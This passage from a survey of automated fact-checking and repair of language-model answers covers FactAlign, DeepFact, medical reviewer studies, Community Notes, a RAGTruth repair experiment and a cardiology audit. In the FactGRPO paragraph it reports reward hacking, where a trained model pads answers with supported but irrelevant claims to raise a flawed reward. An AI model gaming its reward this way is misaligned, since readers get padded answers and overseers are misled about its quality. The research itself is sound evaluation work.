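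- **Sentences:** a sentence is good only if the rater finds support for every claim in it.

Training makes good text more probable and bad text less probable, relative to the model's starting point. The method, an extension of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only these labels and no paired examples of better and worse answers. It minimises a combined loss that gives the sentence labels double weight:

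$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + 2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sentence}}$$

The trained model then writes new answers, the rater labels them, and the process repeats for three rounds. The training data also includes general examples of good and bad responses. Without them, the model often repeated itself.

The table shows the results on LongFact. The claim counts are estimates, calculated from the average number of claims and the average precision.

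| Model | F1@100 | Precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 61.7 → 86.5 | 77.4 → 79.6 | 52 → 108 | 15 → 28 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 66.9 → 82.3 | 74.4 → 78.3 | 61 → 84 | 21 → 23 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0 → 87.3 | 71.9 → 78.5 | 87 → 104 | 34 → 29 |

Gemma's score rose by 25 points mainly because its answers contained twice as many claims. Precision barely improved, so each answer also contained almost twice as many unsupported claims. Llama's improvement is more convincing because it made more supported claims and fewer unsupported ones.

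Amatya and colleagues could reproduce only part of this. The trained model that Huang and Chen released scored 2.7 points higher on F1@100 than it had before training. When Amatya and colleagues trained Gemma themselves, its score fell by 2.6 points instead of rising by about 25. They had left out the general examples, which Huang and Chen's tests had shown to be important. In a separate comparison using Llama 3.1 8B, FactAlign didn't significantly improve precision on biographies or general factual prompts. The team used less training than the original papers, which may explain some of the shortfall.

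Training on a rater's verdicts can also teach a model the rater's mistakes. FactAlign's copy of Wikipedia dates from December 2021. If a model correctly describes an event from 2023, the rater will probably find no support and label the sentence bad, so training makes such statements less likely. Training would also reinforce outdated claims that the old articles support.

The strict rule for sentences makes false alarms more damaging. Suppose the rater wrongly rejects one true claim in ten, and its mistakes are independent. About a third of sentences with four true claims would then count as bad (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%). The model could learn to write shorter, vaguer sentences. Random mistakes may partly cancel out over many examples, but a gap in the evidence affects every claim on the same subject in the same direction.

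Huang and Chen tested the trained models with the same Wikipedia search, so their test would probably miss errors caused by that search. They did compare their rater with SAFE, and the two raters' counts correlated well, at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones. But two raters can count similar numbers of errors in an answer and still disagree about which claims are wrong.

A training signal can also favour the wrong behaviour when every verdict is correct. FactGRPO, another method that Amatya and colleagues tested, bases most of its reward on *S*/(1 + *T*), the number of supported claims divided by one more than the total. An answer with 4 supported claims out of 5 scores 0.67, while one with 16 out of 20 scores 0.76, though both have a precision of 0.8. The extra claims don't have to answer the question. Amatya and colleagues found that the reward rose with the number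 of supported but irrelevant claims, and that 36% of the trained model's biographies contained such claims. They call this reward hacking, meaning that the model exploits a flaw in its reward. But the share was no lower for the other methods that produced long answers, so the result is clearer evidence that the reward encourages padding than that the model learned to pad.

A rater's errors are harder to trace when its verdicts are used to train a model than when they are used to revise an answer. Once thousands of verdicts have changed the model's weights, there is no single snippet to check, and the same error can appear in any later answer.

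## DeepFact: automated checkers and human experts on research reports

Researchers tested SAFE and similar raters mostly on biographies and general questions, treating human labels as correct. Human labels are less dependable for the long reports that "deep research" systems write after searching the web and reading scientific papers. A sentence in such a report may combine findings from several papers, and checking it can take a specialist hours. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how well people and programs check these reports and found that specialists working alone missed many errors in reports on their own fields.

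### Sentences that need whole papers

Huang and colleagues asked whether the wider scientific literature supports each sentence in a report. They chose this test over checking each sentence only against the source it cites, because some sentences have no citation and a cited paper may be outdated or disputed.

One report stated that 75% of US participants in a 2024 trial called PILLAR preferred an injected HIV-prevention drug to daily pills. The expert labelled the sentence contradictory because PILLAR was still running and the press release that the report cited described different groups of patients. A quick search could still seem to confirm the figure, because other studies had found similar preferences.

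The benchmark, DeepFact-Bench, contains 944 sentences from 20 reports, and each sentence has a label and a written reason. A sentence is supported only if evidence backs every part of it. It is contradictory if any part is contradicted, and inconclusive if no part is contradicted but at least one is unsettled. The main results come from 621 sentences in 15 reports on subjects such as public health, education and control theory. The researchers favoured sentences central to a report's argument or doubted by an automatic checker, so the error rates don't describe research reports in general.

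### Specialists working alone

The specialists were PhD students, each with at least one first-author, peer-reviewed paper in the area. They wrote research questions, received reports from three deep research systems, and each chose the three reports they felt most confident judging. There were fifteen reports in total, so there were probably only five specialists.

To measure their accuracy, the researchers mixed in 143 hidden test claims with known answers, aiming for one supported claim to every four unsupported ones. The supported claims were narrow statements that a model and a person had both confirmed against the cited source. The researchers created the unsupported claims by inserting errors into real sentences. In one, they swapped the author names on two studies of antibiotic resistance. In another, they changed one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. In a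 third, they changed persistence from one of several factors in language learners' listening scores to the main factor.

The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden test claims correctly, although they knew there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 were false, so rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. The specialists' score therefore mostly reflects the share of planted errors they caught, which was between 53% and 73%, depending on how many of the 23 true claims they judged correctly. The score gives little information about how often they would reject a true claim.

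### Reviewing a program's verdicts

The specialists then reviewed their labels with automated checkers, using a procedure that Huang and colleagues call audit-then-score. A checker judges every sentence, and where it disagrees with the current label, it must submit its own verdict with evidence. An auditor, in this case the specialist, compares the reasons for each verdict and changes the label only if the checker's are stronger. The researchers update the benchmark before scoring the checker.

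The first checker was SmolAgents, a general-purpose search agent running on GPT-4.1. The second and third were versions of the team's own checker, DeepFact-Eval, running on GPT-4.1 and then GPT-5. The specialists' accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4% after the first round, about 86% after the second and 90.9% after the third. The table shows the first-round results.

| Specialist alone | Checker | Specialist after review | Share of hidden claims |
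|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |

SmolAgents was right about 73% of the claims, so specialist and checker together did better than either alone. The specialists rejected wrong advice on 13.3% of all the hidden claims and were misled on 2.8%. The specialist was right and the checker wrong on only about 23 claims, and the specialist gave way on four of them, roughly one in six. When the checker was right and the specialist wrong, the specialist accepted the correction in about 32 of 40 cases.

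The procedure sends only disputed claims for review, so specialists had no chance to correct mistakes that the checker had also made. No group reviewed the disputed claims again without a checker's help, so part of the improvement may come from taking a second look. Too few of the hidden claims were true to measure how often specialists would accept a false alarm.

Building the benchmark took more than 400 expert-hours. The specialists spent about two thirds of their time on the test set making the first, unaided labels, and each later round took less time because fewer disputes remained.

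### How DeepFact-Eval searches

DeepFact-Eval first reads the whole report to work out what a sentence means in context. It then writes up to five search queries covering different parts of the subject, retrieves documents through Google, and has a smaller model summarise them.

Summaries leave out details, such as the conditions under which a result held. DeepFact-Eval therefore writes follow-up questions for each document and searches the document's text for answers. If the evidence is still insufficient, it can repeat the process once with new queries. It then gives a verdict and an explanation that draws on the documents.

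DeepFact-Eval checked the claim that two common scoring methods for short answers become less suitable as answers grow longer. It found some papers showing that the methods are standard for short answers, and others showing that scores of this kind match human judgements poorly for long ones. It combined these findings and correctly concluded that the claim was supported.

DeepFact-Eval can still miss a small error in a long sentence. One report correctly named three question sets used to test a research agent, but said they all required several steps of reasoning. One of the sets, Natural Questions, consists mainly of single-step questions. DeepFact-Eval confirmed the names and accepted the sentence.

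### Why snippet checkers reject supported sentences

Huang and colleagues compared DeepFact-Eval with SAFE, VeriScore and other checkers. VeriScore extracts only claims that can be checked against a source, using the text just around each sentence for context. It then searches for each claim and judges it from the search snippets. GPT-Researcher, the best of the other research agents tested, plans its own searches and writes up what it finds.

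The table shows results with GPT-4.1. The accuracy and cost figures are from the paper. The middle columns are estimates based on the reported precision and recall. They are for 100 sentences, of which about 61 are supported and 39 are unsupported. Inconclusive sentences count as unsupported here.

| Checker | Accuracy | Unsupported sentences caught, of 39 | Supported sentences flagged, of 61 | Cost per sentence |
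|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 30 | 38 | negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 31 | 36 | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 9 | 1 | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten sentences at a time | 76.3% | 22 | 7 | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 30 | 7 | $1.16 |

DeepFact-Eval caught about as many unsupported sentences as SAFE and VeriScore did, and outscored them almost entirely because it raised fewer false alarms. About four fifths of its flags were right, compared with fewer than half of theirs. Accepting every sentence would have scored about 61%, higher than SAFE or VeriScore. GPT-Researcher accepted almost all the supported sentences but also about three quarters of the unsupported ones, often because a source discussed the same topic without backing the statement.

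Snippet checkers raise so many false alarms partly because a search engine's extract rarely contains the evidence, and they usually label a claim unsupported when they find no direct support. For example, the conclusion that the two scoring methods suit long answers poorly was drawn from several papers, so it may not appear in any single line.

The way the researchers combined verdicts also lowered the scores. SAFE and VeriScore judge separate claims, but the benchmark has one label per sentence, so a sentence failed if any of its claims was rejected, as with FactAlign's sentence labels. Under this rule, a checker that accepts three quarters of true claims would accept only about 42% of sentences with three true claims (0.75³), close to SAFE's 41%. SAFE may therefore judge individual claims considerably better than its score suggests, though a reviser that acted on every flagged claim would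 still alter many correct sentences.

DeepFact-Eval costs $1.16 a sentence, so checking a report with 300 factual sentences would cost about $350. Checking related sentences in groups of ten would cut this to about $63. The estimates above suggest that grouping lets through 17 of the 39 unsupported sentences instead of 9, though the paper describes the loss of accuracy as minor.

DeepFact-Eval's score also depends on the model it uses. It reached 87.2% with GPT-5 and 72.5% with Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model. Models have improved since then, so the same search procedure would probably score higher today.

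### Comparing the checkers with the experts

DeepFact-Eval's 83.4% isn't comparable with the specialists' 60.8% or 90.9%, because the checkers were scored on all 621 sentences, which were mostly supported, and the specialists on the 143 hidden claims, which were mostly false. In the first audit round, SmolAgents and the specialists judged the same hidden claims, so their results can be compared directly. SmolAgents got 73% right, and the specialists got 61% right before they saw its verdicts. On the full test set, SmolAgents scored 68.8%, well below DeepFact-Eval.

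The comparison between checkers has a different problem, because DeepFact-Eval helped produce the labels. It proposed every change in the second and third rounds. If a specialist accepted a wrong proposal, the benchmark would count DeepFact-Eval's mistake as correct and mark down any checker that judged the sentence correctly. SAFE, VeriScore and GPT-Researcher were not used to propose changes.

This advantage probably doesn't explain the whole gap. SmolAgents also proposed changes and scored about the same as GPT-Researcher, which did not. DeepFact-Eval led GPT-Researcher by about 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 23, but without independent labels nobody can tell how much of that lead comes from the advantage. The problem could also grow, since Huang and colleagues plan to have models do most future auditing. As a safeguard, experts will review the benchmark again whenever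 more than 5% of its verdicts have changed.

The team's best reply is a test on three datasets that DeepFact-Eval did not help create. SciFact contains claims based on scientific papers, Factcheck-Bench is Wang and colleagues' set of claims from ChatGPT answers, and ExpertQA contains model answers to questions written by experts. The researchers reviewed cases in which DeepFact-Eval disagreed with the original label and estimated how often DeepFact-Eval was actually wrong.

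| Dataset | Claims tested | Agreement with original labels | Estimated accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 188 | 84.6% | 94.7% |
| Factcheck-Bench | 200 | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| ExpertQA | 200 | 55.0% | none given |

The agreement on SciFact and Factcheck-Bench shows that DeepFact-Eval's performance doesn't depend on labels it helped to write. The higher estimates are weaker evidence because the researchers reviewed only disagreements, as in the comparison between SAFE and crowd workers, and such a review can raise a checker's score but not lower it.

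DeepFact-Eval disagreed with SciFact's labels in 29 cases. In 12 of them, the researchers decided that the dataset's evidence didn't justify its label. For the other 17, experts compared the two sides' reasons without knowing which side each came from. They preferred the dataset's reasons in six cases and DeepFact-Eval's in four, and couldn't decide on seven. The 94.7% estimate counts the first 12 cases as correct answers for DeepFact-Eval and assumes that it was right in about 40% of the undecided ones. If only the four cases where experts preferred its reasons were counted in its favor, the estimate would be 86.7%.

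The ExpertQA results are harder to interpret. The original experts had labelled half of the 200 sentences "definitely correct" and half "definitely incorrect", so DeepFact-Eval's 55% agreement with them is little better than guessing. Yet when new experts judged 30 of the disputed sentences without seeing either verdict, they agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28. Either the original labels were poor, or the new experts, who could use search engines and language models, tended to reach the same answers as a checker built from the same tools.

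Some disputes came from the wording of the claim. One Factcheck-Bench claim was that Lawson, a convenience-store chain, "was first established in 1975". That is correct for the Japanese company, but the brand began with an American dairy store in 1939. DeepFact-Eval rejected the claim, and the researchers agreed with the rejection. But in an answer about the Japanese company, changing the date to 1939 would introduce an error.

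### What medical reviewers overlooked and disputed

Two studies of medical text help show whether the specialists' low score was unusual. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) examined chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections. Medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers first looked for errors in the answers, and so did GPT-5. Most of the passages on which these first reviews disagreed then went to medical experts, who used their training and experience, and to fact-checkers, who had to find published evidence.

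An individual first reviewer caught only about a fifth of the errors that later reviewers confirmed. GPT-5 caught 71% of those confirmed by medical experts and 80% of those confirmed by fact-checkers. These figures favor GPT-5 because its objections helped select the passages for further review and the later reviewers read its comments. New runs of GPT-5 and Gemini scored lower but still caught far more errors than an individual first reviewer.

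If few of a checker's flags count as correct, the cause may be these missed errors rather than a poor checker. When Cecil and Freedman used only the passages on which all the first reviewers agreed, 2% of GPT-5's flags counted as correct. After the later reviews, 90% did, because many of the apparent false alarms were errors that people had overlooked.

The later reviewers often disagreed with one another. Medical experts and fact-checkers gave the same verdict on 73% of the passages. In 18% of cases only the medical expert found an error, and in 9% only the fact-checker did. Two medical experts agreed with each other 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers 67% of the time. Most of these passages were disputed, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

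Some of the disagreement may come from differences between clinical experience and published sources. The reviewers also had different ideas about what counts as an error. Some objected to missing information or faulty citations, which the first reviewers' instructions had largely excluded. In 12% of their initial judgements, the medical experts said they needed to do more research before deciding.

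Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decide less, communicate more*, studied disagreement over health claims on Reddit. Five clinical experts each judged 20 claims, using the original posts and ten summaries of clinical trials per claim. The team met to discuss disagreements and refine the instructions, then measured agreement on the last five claims.

Kappa measures agreement between people. It is 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The experts' kappa was 0.71 on whether a trial tested the relevant treatment, but only 0.16 on whether the trial was relevant overall and 0.12 on whether the evidence supported the claim. Kappa can be low even when people often agree, if most judgements fall under one label. Of the 25 final judgements, 20 were "no relevant abstracts", and all five experts chose that label for three of the five claims. The low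 figures therefore exaggerate the disagreement, and they are based on very few claims.

The experts' reasons are more informative than the scores. Some claims were too vague to have one answer. A person with ADHD wrote that herbs could help with "regulating the cycle", which some experts took to mean easing menstrual symptoms and others to mean skipping menstruation. The person also assumed that their menstrual cycle affected how well their ADHD medication worked. The experts considered that premise wrong but disagreed about whether it should affect the verdict on herbs.

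The experts also disagreed about how serious an error was. Another post suggested pineapple juice for sinus problems. If the writer expected relief within days, the claim was false, but one expert might call the error minor while another might call the advice dangerous. The experts often accepted each other's written explanations even when their labels differed. Joseph and colleagues conclude that a medical checker should ask what the person means and explain the evidence instead of returning a single verdict. A system that revises chatbot answers could likewise add a missing condition to a vague claim instead of replacing the claim.

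### Automated and human fact-checks on X

Studies on the social network X compare automated checkers with professional or volunteer fact-checkers. Users there can ask the chatbot Grok whether a post is true. An early version of one study, *@Grok Is This True?*, found that on a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings matched those of professional fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers matched one another 64.0% of the time. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite later figures from the same research, based on 188 posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. In these later figures, Grok agreed with the professionals about as often as they agreed with each other, but they disagreed too often for their ratings to establish how accurate Grok was.

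Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared a language-model system with volunteers on X's Community Notes, where contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts and other contributors rate the notes. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The system used Grok to search for evidence and GPT-5 mini to decide whether a post needed a note and to write it. Over three months it published 1,614 notes, which the researchers compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

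A smaller share of the system's notes became public, 13% compared with 18% of the human notes. X let automated writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so automated notes usually arrived later and received fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the system's notes had a slightly higher average helpfulness score than the human notes, 0.21 against 0.18. Most people who rated both kinds of note on the same post gave them the same rating. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by Miller, Baxter and colleagues at X (2026), reports that the company's own automated writer produced 52% of the notes that raters found helpful enough to show in June 2026.

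Helpfulness ratings don't directly measure accuracy, but raters could also give reasons for a poor rating. They marked the system's notes as incorrect in 24% of unfavourable ratings, about the same as the 23% for human notes. They were much more likely to mark the system's notes as unnecessary (37% compared with 26%), often because the system had treated a joke, satire or an opinion as a factual claim.

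## Delete, replace or rewrite: a repair experiment on RAGTruth

Once a verifier has flagged a claim, systems differ in how they repair it. RARR changes a few words, FAVA removes whole sentences, and FactCorrector rewrites the answer without the claims it couldn't settle. These systems also use different models, prompts and searches, so we can't tell from their scores which kind of repair works best. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat of Leiden University kept the verifier and the flagged claims the same and varied only the repair.

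### One verifier and three repairs

The answers came from *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a dataset in which six language models summarised news stories, answered everyday questions from three passages, and described restaurants and nightlife venues from database entries and customer reviews. Human annotators then marked any text that the source contradicted or didn't support.

The Leiden team trained a detector, a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, to pick out answers that probably contained an error. It flagged 916 of the 2,700 test answers, and a simple program split these into 7,926 claims. The verifier, Qwen 2.5 32B, then compared each claim with the whole source. Its score was the probability it gave to "Yes", as a share of its probabilities for "Yes" and "No":

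$$P(\text{support}) = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

Claims that scored at least 0.5 stayed in the answer, and the other 3,014 went to repair. The researchers compared the untouched answers with three repaired versions:

- **Deletion** removes every flagged claim.
- **Substitution** replaces the claim with the piece of source text that overlaps with it most. If the replacement fails a final check, the program deletes the claim.
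- **Rewriting** has a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, reword the claim. If the new wording fails the check, the program tries substitution and then deletion.

The final check rejects any replacement that contains a number, date or name missing from the source, and runs the verifier again on the edited text. The smaller model proposed 1,686 rewrites, and 913 passed.

| What happened to the 3,014 flagged claims | Deletion | Substitution | Rewriting |
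|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten | 0 | 0 | 913 |
| Replaced with source text | 0 | 766 | 459 |
| Deleted | 3,014 | 2,248 | 1,642 |

Even the rewriting version deleted more than half of the flagged claims, so the experiment compares pure deletion with two mixed methods that also delete many claims.

### What the repairs did to two claims

| | News summary | Restaurant description |
|---|---|---|
| Source | "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison." | "... the menu is too scattered and overwhelming." |
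| Draft claim | "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." | "The ambiance is classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements." |
| Deletion | (nothing) | (nothing) |
| Substitution | "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison." | "Additionally, the menu is too scattered and overwhelming." |
| Rewriting | "She could face 15 years in prison." | "The ambiance is classy and casual." |

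In the news summary, the source supports the prison term but not the arrest date. Deletion loses both, while the other two repairs lose only the date. If the program had split the sentence into two claims, deletion could have kept the prison term.

In the restaurant description, substitution replaced a remark about the atmosphere with a complaint about the menu. The new sentence came straight from the source, so it passed the final check, which tests whether the source supports the replacement but not whether the subject stays the same. The experiment's measure of retained text counts the new sentence's characters as kept, although the original meaning is gone.

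### Fewer judged errors, but less text

Three models then judged the answers: Qwen 2.5 32B again, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B. A judge counted an answer as faulty if it found at least one unsupported passage. Brackets show the change from the untouched answers, in percentage points. Some figures for the untouched and substituted answers are calculated from other results in the paper.

| | Untouched | Deletion | Substitution | Rewriting |
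|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text kept | 100% | 64.3% | about 75% | 80.1% |
| Claims kept or replaced | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Faulty, according to Qwen | 93.6% | 54.4% (−39.2) | 61.9% (−31.7) | 65.2% (−28.4) |
| Faulty, according to Llama | 91.4% | 65.3% (−26.1) | 69.1% (−22.3) | 70.5% (−20.9) |
| Faulty, according to Gemma | 99.2% | 95.0% (−4.3) | 96.4% (−2.8) | 97.7% (−1.5) |

The repairs ranked in the same order under all three judges. Deletion removed the most judged errors and kept the least text, while rewriting removed the fewest errors and kept the most text. The gap between substitution and rewriting was small, and it wasn't statistically significant with Llama as judge.

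Like factual precision, this measure can improve simply because a system deletes more, as Mulakkayala and colleagues themselves warn. Deleting the same number of claims at random would probably also have lowered the rates, but the experiment didn't test this.

The size of the improvement is much less certain than the ranking of the repair methods. The reduction from deletion was nine times as large with Qwen as judge as with Gemma, mainly because Gemma judged almost every answer faulty. Among the 176 answers that the human annotators had marked clean, Qwen judged 74% faulty before any repair, Llama 78% and Gemma 98%. Qwen's verdicts were also inconsistent. After deletion, the answers contained only claims that Qwen had accepted as verifier, but as judge it still marked text as unsupported in 54% of those answers.

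The results also depended on the task. With Qwen as judge, deletion cut the share of faulty answers by about 48 points for news summaries and for question answering, but by only 34 points for business descriptions, which made up 63% of the answers.

### Edits to clean answers

The system edited 147 of the 176 clean answers, or 83.5%. Deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each edited answer. Deletion kept 74.6% of the text of the clean answers, while rewriting kept 90.0%.

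The verifier's false alarms explain most of these edits. The researchers compared its verdicts with the human annotations for the 6,921 claims they could match to the original text.

| | Annotators marked an error | Annotators marked no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier flagged | 1,035 | 1,549 | 2,584 |
| Verifier accepted | 171 | 4,166 | 4,337 |
| Total | 1,206 | 5,715 | 6,921 |

The verifier caught 1,035 of the 1,206 errors, a recall of 0.858. But only 1,035 of its 2,584 flags fell on errors, so its flag precision was 0.401. Flagging only claims that scored below 0.1 would have raised precision to just 0.464. The system would have flagged 451 fewer correct claims but missed 83 more errors.

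The 83.5% figure makes the whole system look worse than it was, because it covers only the clean answers that the detector had wrongly flagged. Another 1,581 clean answers never reached the verifier, so the system edited about 8% of all clean answers in the test set. The detector also missed 203 faulty answers, which went unrepaired.

This detector was the best of five training runs, so another run might have produced one that selected a noisier set of answers. This is probably a minor problem because, although one run failed, the other four had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) between 77.5 and 79.6.

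Incomplete human labels are a bigger concern. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rechecked RAGTruth's test answers and reported 1.68 times more cases of unsupported content than the original annotators had found. They also cite an earlier recheck of 408 answers, which raised the number of marked passages from 86 to 865. So some of the Leiden verifier's false alarms were probably real errors, as with the medical answers that Cecil and Freedman studied. But Yu and colleagues used a language model to choose which answers people should review again, so their new labels may favour the kinds of error that models notice.

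Mulakkayala and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how many edits to clean answers removed overlooked errors and how many did damage. The audit of cardiology answers, by contrast, traced damage to individual corrections.

### Measuring what is left

The Leiden experiment didn't measure whether the repaired answers were complete, readable or helpful. An answer can still tell readers what they wanted to know after losing a third of its text, or become useless without one key sentence. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, propose a more direct measure of whether the remaining text contains enough correct information to answer the question.

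They developed it for conformal filtering, which deletes claims to meet a statistical target. The program scores each claim and deletes those below a threshold. It sets the threshold using earlier answers with known errors, so that a chosen share of new answers, such as 95%, should contain no errors. An empty answer counts as free of errors, and strict targets produce many empty answers. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a 95% target left text in only 10% to 51% of answers, depending on the model and dataset. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) reports a range of 17% to 60% for the same target. The lowest figure came from GPT-6 Luna, so using a recent model didn't prevent empty answers.

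A reviser can also make a doubtful claim less specific. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) have the model rate its confidence in each claim and write a series of vaguer versions of the doubtful ones. Their method keeps the most specific version that reaches a chosen confidence level. For example, a model with low confidence in the day Amelia Earhart was born could still give the month and year.

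To measure how much information survives, the researchers count how many people or things a claim could describe:

$$I(c) = 1 - \frac{\log(\text{number that fit claim } c)}{\log(\text{number of that type})}$$

The public database Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom about 20,000 were born in London and 135,000 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39, "born in England" scores 0.28, and a deleted claim scores 0. Averaged across levels of retained information, making claims vaguer gave an error rate 21% lower than deleting them for biographies, and 13% lower for LongFact prompts.

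The method relies on the model's own confidence and doesn't look up evidence, so it will leave confident mistakes in place. But making claims vaguer could suit a verifier with many false alarms, because a vaguer version of a true claim is still true. Another option is to leave the text alone and mark the doubtful claims for the reader, which *HallucinationHunter* offers as an alternative to removing them.

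### When the source is wrong

RAGTruth's annotators judged answers only against the source. If a model wrote that a restaurant took credit cards and the source didn't mention it, they marked the statement as an error even though it might be true. Niu and colleagues labelled 1,928 of the 14,289 marked passages as possibly true. Deleting one of these passages is correct by RAGTruth's standard, but it may remove a true fact that is useful to the reader.

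The opposite problem arises when the source contains a mistake and the model corrects it. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student's essay that calls Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period. A model asked to summarise the essay might call him a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period. That description is true, but it misrepresents the essay and hides the mistake from a teacher who relies on the summary. The researchers call this harmful factuality.

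To measure harmful factuality, the researchers replaced names and other details in 1,000 Wikipedia texts with wrong ones, then asked models to summarise the texts, rephrase them or answer questions about them. They counted a case of harmful factuality when the output contained the original detail instead of the planted one. They used two methods to choose the wrong details. One picked a word that a language model represents as similar to the original, and the other had GPT-4o choose a plausible substitute.

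With the first method, GPT-4o's summaries restored 5.4% of the original details, repeated 10.7% of the planted errors, and left out most of the rest. The model therefore corrected nearly a third of the altered details it mentioned, compared with about a tenth with the second method. The first method could replace a name of several words with a single word, so some of its errors may have looked odd enough for the model to correct them.

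Larger models usually corrected more. With the first method, the correction rate in summaries was 1.9% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 4.8% for one with 8 billion. One exception was the small reasoning model o4-mini, which had a higher rate than o1. Telling GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to use only the given text roughly halved their rates.

The right repair therefore depends on what the user asked for. Someone who wants a summary of the essay needs the student's mistake left in, while someone who asks when Confucius lived needs it corrected. The Leiden system is built for the first request. If the essay never mentioned China, the system's final check would reject a correction that mentioned it. RARR, which searches the web, would be more likely to make the correction, and the summary would then misreport the essay.

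A reviser could satisfy both readers by reporting what the essay says and adding that it is wrong. Models seldom do this without being asked. With the first method, only 0.65% of GPT-4o's summaries included both the planted error and the original detail, and some of those confused the two instead of pointing out the mistake.

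## Cardiology guidelines: an audit of every flagged claim

The Leiden team couldn't tell how many of its verifier's apparent false alarms were real errors that RAGTruth's annotators had missed. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid dealt with this problem in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (November 2026) by examining every flagged claim by hand. They also followed the claims through correction to count the true ones that the system turned into errors.

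### How the system answers and checks

The European Society of Cardiology (ESC) publishes guidelines that contain exact thresholds and graded recommendations. The words "is recommended" mark the strongest grade, Class I, and "should be considered" marks Class IIa. A person can therefore check a claim against a specific line in a table. The society revises its guidelines every few years, so a model may have learned an outdated edition.

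The researchers prepared 160 questions: 80 on the 2025 guideline for heart-valve disease, 50 on atrial fibrillation (2024), 20 on diseases of the heart muscle (2023) and 10 on prevention (2021). A hundred describe a patient, using details from published case reports, and the other 60 ask directly about thresholds and criteria. Baghirli, a practising internist, reviewed all 160, and 40 needed corrections.

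The system works in five stages. GPT-5.4 first answers the question from memory in six or seven sentences, with instructions not to hedge. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, splits the answer into claims. The system retrieves five guideline passages for each general medical claim, and GPT-4.1-mini labels the claim supported, refuted or unverifiable. If it labels any claim refuted, GPT-5.4 rewrites the answer, and the system splits and checks the new version. It can repeat this correction up to three times. Unverifiable claims, including statements about the individual patient, don't trigger a rewrite.

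Masimov and colleagues compared four ways of searching the guidelines. One keeps each table of recommendations as a single passage. The other three give every recommendation its own passage, and differ in whether they search all four guidelines, only the guideline the question came from, or only the relevant section of that guideline.

Three runs of each set-up produced 1,920 final answers. In each run, all four set-ups checked the same new draft, so differences between their first rounds of flags come from the search or from random variation in the verifier.

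### What the flags were

The verifier flagged 606 claims in the first round of checking. Many were repeats, because the same claim could appear in several drafts and all four set-ups checked each draft. Grouping the repeats left 160 distinct claims.

| Class | Flags | Share of flags | Distinct claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real error | 284 | 47% | 59 |
| Verifier mistake | 235 | 39% | 75 |
| Backed by another source | 50 | 8% | 18 |
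| Follows another guideline version | 37 | 6% | 8 |

Real errors contradict the guideline, though most were close to what it says. Of the 59 distinct errors, 25 gave a wrong number and 14 misstated the strength or logic of a recommendation, such as by changing "should be considered" to "is recommended". Eight gave the wrong class or level of evidence, and six applied a recommendation to the wrong group of patients. The remaining six cited part of a guideline for something it doesn't contain.

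Verifier mistakes are claims that agree with the guideline but that GPT-4.1-mini refuted. The task is hard because the verifier has to decide whether five short passages concern the same patients as the claim, and whether different wording or units mean the same thing. The way the program split the answer can also create an apparent contradiction.

Some claims were correct according to another source, and the guideline did not directly contradict them. The verifier should have labelled these unverifiable, which would have left them unchanged.

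Claims in the last class follow a different edition of the guideline. *2025 ESC/EACTS Valvular Guidelines* explains that the new valve guideline lowered an age cut-off from 75 to 70 for patients with a narrowed aortic valve. Above that age, doctors should generally favour a replacement valve inserted through a catheter. A model that had learned the earlier edition would give the cut-off as 75.

This problem extends beyond cardiology. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), Google researchers and the medical publisher BMJ tested models on 4,561 clinical scenarios and found that the models still had trouble adapting to updated guidance. A reader who wants current advice would reasonably count an outdated claim as an error. Counting the 37 flagged claims that were outdated as errors raises overall flag precision from 47% to 53%.

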